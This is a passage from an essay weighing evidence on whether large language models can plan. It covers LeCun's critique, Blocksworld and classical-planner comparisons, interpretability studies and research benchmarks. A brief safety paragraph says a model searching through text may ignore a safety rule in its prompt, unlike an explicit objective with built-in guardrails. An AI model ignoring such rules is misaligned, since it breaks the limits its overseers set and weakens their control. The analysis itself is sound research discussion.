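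LeCun may be right that chains of thought waste computation. They use a full forward pass even for words like "the" and "of", and the robot planners show that predicting abstract representations can take much less computation than predicting pixels. But text is already far more abstract than pixels, so the same approach may save less there, and LeCun gave neither interviewer a measurement for text. In any case, inefficiency is claim (c). He also told Fridman that his design would be Turing complete, meaning it could run any computation given enough time and memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta list a proof that transformers with unlimited chains of thought are Turing complete too.

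LeCun still sometimes makes a stronger claim, as when he told Gamble that LLMs "don't have any ability to really search for an answer". This is consistent with what he told Manyika only if "LLM" means a pure LLM, excluding the systems he agreed were searching.

### One spectrum and two uses of "System 2"

Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, argues that LLMs and world models lie on one spectrum rather than being separate kinds of system. An LLM fits the definition of a world model if the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added to the end. JEPA lies at the other end of the spectrum, with richer states and actions.

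Several existing designs lie between LLMs and JEPAs. One predicts several tokens at once, another predicts a summary of the text to come, and a third predicts its own next internal state. All three can learn from ordinary text, whereas a JEPA that plans needs recordings of actions and their results, which are much scarcer. In Dubois's view, a chain of thought lets an LLM plan further ahead without changing the kind of state it works with.

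The formal part of this argument is too broad, because it would also imply that a typewriter has a world model. Adding a token to a text predicts nothing about the world outside the text. Dubois admits that the rule is trivial and that everything of interest is in the choice of tokens. In LeCun's terms, that makes the LLM a policy, or Mode-1. Dubois also grants that current LLMs can't achieve LeCun's ultimate goal, closed-loop planning with an abstract world model. The intermediate designs are better evidence for the spectrum, since they show that developers can move towards JEPA gradually.

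Researchers also disagree about whether to call LLMs System 1. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they generate text token by token and can use chains of thought. Roitman keeps "System 1" for models that make a quick decision in one or a few passes, such as whether an email is spam. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test-Time Memory*, wrote that current LLMs largely behave like System 1, since their architecture has no dedicated mechanism for planning. The two papers could still agree on every fact about LLMs, because Roitman is describing the whole series of passes, while Wang and colleagues are describing what the network does to predict each token.

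### Adding a checker or a planner

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, takes a middle position. He argues that LLMs can't plan reliably by themselves but are good at suggesting plans. In LLM-Modulo, a framework he and his colleagues proposed in 2024, an LLM writes a plan and external programs check it. If they find a fault, they report it to the LLM, which tries again.

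With the toy robot from earlier, the LLM might suggest moving 3 and then 1. The checker would report that this lands on 3 with a cost of 10, and the LLM might then suggest 2 and then 2, which has a cost of 0. If the checker's rules are right, any plan that passes is valid. But the LLM may never suggest a valid plan, and someone has to write the rules, which is feasible for delivery schedules and much harder for clearing a dinner table.

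When the checker predicts the result of each action, the combined system does what LeCun calls planning. He could fairly reply that the LLM only makes suggestions and the checker supplies the world model, but he would then be defending a claim about LLMs alone and giving up claim (b).

Wang and colleagues put the planner inside the network instead. They add a layer that starts from the network's representation of the text, h₀, and plans T steps ahead. It chooses u₁ to u_T to minimise a total cost:

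½ Σ (hₜᵀQₜhₜ + uₜᵀRₜuₜ), where hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜuₜ

Each h is a predicted future state, and each u is an action, here a representation of a future token. The network computes the matrices A, B, Q and R from the text. The layer performs model-predictive control inside the LLM. It passes on only u₁, which helps determine the next token, and then plans again for the token after that.

Adding these layers to existing LLMs raised scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by up to 27.8%. On problems from two other competitions, the share solved at least once in eight attempts doubled or tripled. The predicted states need not match anything in the outside world, since the layers learn them only to produce better text. The method therefore has the form of planning but lacks the learned physics that LeCun wants.

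The layer also combines two processes that LeCun distinguished at New York University, passing a signal forward through layers and optimising an objective. Because its predictions are linear and its objective is quadratic, a fixed series of matrix operations finds the exact optimum in one forward pass. Harder problems don't have such a shortcut.

### Whether search through text is planning

Suppose a reasoning model gets the toy robot's problem. It writes that moving 3 and then 1 would land on 3 and cost 10, that moving 2 twice would reach 4 at no cost, and that it will therefore move 2 twice. The text contains possible actions, their predicted results and a comparison, but the network has no separate world model or cost function, only a policy for writing text. Training has taught that policy to carry out a search, rather than just to produce the results of one as in ordinary amortised inference.

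LeCun's definition excludes the model's search because the network isn't explicitly minimising anything. It may stop too early, get a cost wrong or fail to act on its own comparison. An optimiser always acts on the costs it has calculated, although it can also get stuck on a poor plan, as the single-level robot planner did with the cup. People who count the model's search as planning can point out that LeCun calls human planning System 2 even though it is unreliable in the same ways.

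The distinction matters most for safety. Engineers can build guardrails into an explicit objective, whereas a model searching through text may ignore a safety rule in its prompt. But an LLM can suggest its own subgoals, which LeCun's planners mostly can't do yet.

Experiments can test some of the disagreement. If a model chooses actions by predicting their results, changing what an action leads to should change the model's choice, even in a problem unlike any it was trained on.

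## Do language models plan? The evidence

Researchers began giving LLMs planning problems with checkable answers in 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. The early models did poorly, and LeCun has cited those results to support his claim. Later models have done much better, so it matters which models a study tested.

### Blocksworld and its disguise

The most common test is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In an example from Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a red block is on a blue one, a yellow block is on an orange one, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps:

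1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow down.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on red.

GPT-4's plan took six steps because it unnecessarily moved the red block to the table. The plan still counted as correct, since a program that verifies plans only checks whether every step is legal and the last one reaches the goal.

Blocksworld is an old textbook problem, so a model might solve it from memory. To make recall less useful, PlanBench includes a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words or random strings. A classical planner, a program that searches through legal actions, solves both versions equally easily because it never uses the meanings of the names.

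GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary planning problems, and the older InstructGPT solved 6.8%. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sequence of actions and asked for the resulting state, it was right 31.8% of the time. This second result is stronger evidence against Mode-2 in GPT-4, because a system can't choose actions by their results if it can't predict those results.

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, found similar weaknesses in arithmetic and logic puzzles. GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became nearly perfect at the sizes it had practised but failed at larger ones, and training it on worked solutions didn't fix this. They concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training. However, GPT-3 was trained here only to imitate examples, while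 reasoning models also learn from their own attempts.

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview about a week after its release:

| Problems | Best earlier LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% | 97.8% |
| The same, disguised with misleading words | 4.3% | 52.8% |
| The same, disguised with random strings | 0% | 37.3% |
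| Blocksworld, plans of 20 to 40 steps | not tested | 23.6% |

This was a big improvement, but o1-preview's performance still depended heavily on familiar words and short plans. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in only 27% of problems and wrote out a full plan anyway in 54%. With so few blocks, an exhaustive search would have run out of options and shown that no plan existed. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved every solvable problem in the three short sets in about a quarter of a second each.

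### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a deeper limit. They used four puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared ordinary LLMs with reasoning models on puzzles of varying difficulty. On easy puzzles, the ordinary LLMs did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models had no general method for solving problems.

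Some of the collapse came from the tests. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that had no solution, because a boat that holds three can't get six or more pairs of people across. The Tower of Hanoi also required long answers, with at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 32,767 for 15. Some models stopped partway and wrote that they were doing so to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though he ran only a few trials.

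This reply doesn't explain all the failures. At about ten tokens a move, the token limit should have allowed 12 disks, but Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine. The program is also weak evidence of planning, since many programming courses teach the standard solution to the Tower of Hanoi. Each move in that solution follows from a simple rule, so a long Hanoi puzzle mostly tests whether a model can follow the rule thousands of times without a mistake. The results are therefore more relevant to claim (c), that LLMs plan unreliably, than to whether they can plan at all.

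### Frontier models against classical planners

In July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* compared nine LLMs with Fast Downward and still found that even the best LLMs weren't robust planners. A few months later, this was no longer true of the newest models.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems in eight domains taken from the 2023 International Planning Competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while some of these have 477 and need more than 1,000 steps. The LLMs had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The team later added Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model:

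| System | Ordinary wording | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Scorpion Maidu, a very good planner that won one of the main tracks at the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini solved 245 problems, and still solved 231 when they were disguised.

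Gemini's chains of thought show that it often recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, including Blocksworld, and it may then have remembered how to solve them. But in the other four, which it never recognised, it solved 134 disguised problems compared with 141 ordinary ones, so recall of a known domain can't explain much of its success there.

It is less clear whether the model was searching. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up, a simple recipe that always works and requires no comparison of alternatives. Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, is a better test because it has no easy recipe and a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Gemini still solved 14 when the problems were disguised, so it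 can handle some problems that need foresight, though it does better on other kinds of problems.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, examined how Gemini 3 Pro solves Blocksworld. In their simplest example, the model has to move a block with seven others on top of it onto a block with three on top. Removing each of those ten blocks takes two steps, and moving the block itself takes two more, so the shortest plan has 22 steps. Across all their problems, the model wrote about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan. At that rate, this example would take about 1,000 tokens.

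The steady rate suggests that the model traces what is on top of each block and then works through the list. If it were comparing many complete plans, the token count would probably grow faster than the plan's length. Bohnet and colleagues think the model simulates each step, but they can't rule out that it repeats a pattern. Google's interface gave them only summaries of the model's reasoning.

The paper describes the plans as close to optimal, but its detailed figures are less impressive. With one target block in each tower, Gemini solved about 58% of the problems but found the shortest plan for only 21%. With two target blocks in each tower, it solved about as many but found the shortest plan for only 10%. Clearing one tower at a time is no longer ideal in that arrangement, and the model seems to have used a wasteful method. When the problems were disguised as operations on an abstract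 graph, Gemini still solved some very large ones, though it began to fail earlier.

Replacing the names in a planning problem still hurts weaker models a lot. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, a 2024 model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5% to 40.0% because it increasingly wrote malformed or illegal actions. The test is well controlled, since the rules and the shortest plans never changed, but with only 40 problems, the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

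The best language models no longer fail at formal planning the way early ones did. LeCun can still point out that an LLM needs racks of expensive chips for problems that classical planners often solve in seconds on one processor core. Classical planners are also still clearly better at finding the shortest plan and proving that it is the shortest.

### Plans and boards inside the network

To find out whether a model has a plan before it starts writing, researchers have to examine the numbers inside the network while it runs, because success rates can't show this.

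In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one example, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model had written any of the second line, they found active features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, for "rabbit" and "habit". The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

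"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" tested whether a model's feature for "rabbit" affected how it wrote a line of rhyming poetry. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to "green". The model had therefore chosen the line's last word in advance and was picking earlier words to lead up to it.

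This is evidence against the view that LLMs only ever look one word ahead. It also means that a single forward pass can set a goal for later passes, which makes claim (a) less clear-cut. But setting a goal is only part of planning. Two candidate words were active at once, which is a little like considering alternatives, but the experiment didn't show the model predicting how each line would turn out and comparing the results. A model trained on thousands of poems could have learned to pick a good rhyme without making that comparison.

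Dubois cites other work in which researchers predicted general properties of a whole response from the model's hidden states before it had written anything. They used a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activity. But if a type of question usually gets a long answer, a probe could predict the length from the type of question, even if the model had no plan.

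The best evidence for an internal model of the world comes from board games. OthelloGPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal Othello moves from lists of moves, without being given the board itself. Researchers could read the state of the board from its internal activity with more than 99% accuracy. When they edited that activity to represent a different board, the predicted moves changed to match. Other researchers found board states in transformers trained on chess games.

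OthelloGPT has one part of LeCun's planner, a representation of the current state. But it was trained only to predict legal moves, so its training didn't reward searching for good ones. Neither the couplets nor the board games show a network searching over alternatives internally.

Models do search in their written reasoning, though poorly. Shojaee and colleagues found that on puzzles of medium difficulty, reasoning models worked through many wrong solutions before they reached the right one. On the hardest puzzles, they tended to settle on an early wrong answer and use up their remaining tokens on it.

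### Mathematics and research

Formal puzzles come with a complete list of legal actions. Research doesn't, and nobody can recall the solution to an open problem.

Mathematics offers the clearest examples. The invariant subspace problem had been open for decades. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. An internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, so the answer is no, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) described the result in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

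We can't tell from a finished proof how the model found it, because the proof leaves out the dead ends. But it is hard to see how anyone could reach a result like this without trying ideas that fail. LeCun's point about symbols may explain why LLMs succeed in mathematics, but it doesn't support his claim that agents based on LLMs do no reasoning.

Choosing experiments is closer to planning in LeCun's sense, because a good choice depends on predicting what each experiment could show. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and Claude drew conclusions from the results. Claude used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task.

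That result depends on software around the model, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a harness. The harness writes prompts, calls tools, tracks the state of the task and takes the model through a repeated cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, much like the loop in model-predictive control. LeCun could therefore say that *TasteVal* is little evidence about an LLM alone, but it still counts against claim (b). This objection doesn't apply to the results of Corrêa and colleagues, because their models worked without tools.

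Models have done less well on other research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave six recent models tasks from its staff's work. No model met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

A system that carefully compared its options shouldn't rely so much on its first attempt. One would expect these habits from System 1, even though the models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. The habits support claim (c), but they don't show that the models can't compare alternatives. The same models do so when solving math problems, where it is easier to tell that a first attempt has failed.

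### A direct comparison with a world model

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) compared LLMs with an agent trained on an explicit model of a game. They invented the game, called FLUX, so that no LLM could have read about it. It starts with the numbers 2, 1, 3, 1, 2 in a row. On each turn, a player doubles one number or halves it, rounding down, and a number that reaches zero disappears. One player, the Shrinker, wins if only one number is left. The other, the Amplifier, wins if the total goes above 20. If neither has won by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain, and otherwise the Amplifier wins.

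An LLM turned a game's written rules into an exact simulator, and a learning agent played 30,000 practice games in it. Three other players, the LLMs GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, got only the rules and the current board. Over 600 games, the trained agent won 79.0%, the LLMs won 11.3%, and invalid moves accounted for the rest. The LLMs lost track of the total and tried to change numbers that had already disappeared.

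The comparison has several problems that weaken its apparent support for LeCun. The LLMs date from 2024 and January 2025, and they were playing their first games against an opponent with 30,000 games of practice. The trained agent also didn't plan during play. It had learned a table of values for each move in each position, and it looked up the best move. In LeCun's terms, that is a Mode-1 policy trained with the help of a world model.

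The trained agent wasn't especially strong either. As the Shrinker, it lost all 1,000 games against a hand-written rule that looked only one move ahead. Against the same Shrinker, the LLMs won between 10% and 16% of their games. They played badly, but a very simple strategy would have been enough to do better. Alaswad and colleagues call the experiment a case study and say it doesn't show that world models are better in general.

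### Pictures and robots

FLUX takes place entirely in text, so it can't test claim (d), that LLMs can't plan in the physical world. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) is more relevant. It tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and slightly altered questions.

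Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text. LeCun would expect this, because a model that has misread a picture will reason about the wrong scene however much it writes. But the test consists of questions about pictures and doesn't require the model to act, so it shows a weakness in perception, which would also harm planning, rather than an inability to plan.

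Robots provide a more direct test. π0.5-DROID, the robot model that placed a cup about as often as the kind of planner LeCun favors, was adapted from a language model that also accepts images, and it produces movements instead of sentences. Its success counts against LeCun's remark that LLMs are "completely useless" for video, at least if he includes models adapted in this way.

It doesn't refute claim (d), however, because moving one cup takes little planning. A harder test would give π0.5-DROID and the planner a long chore in an unfamiliar kitchen, such as clearing the dinner table, which LeCun often mentions, and then change something halfway through.
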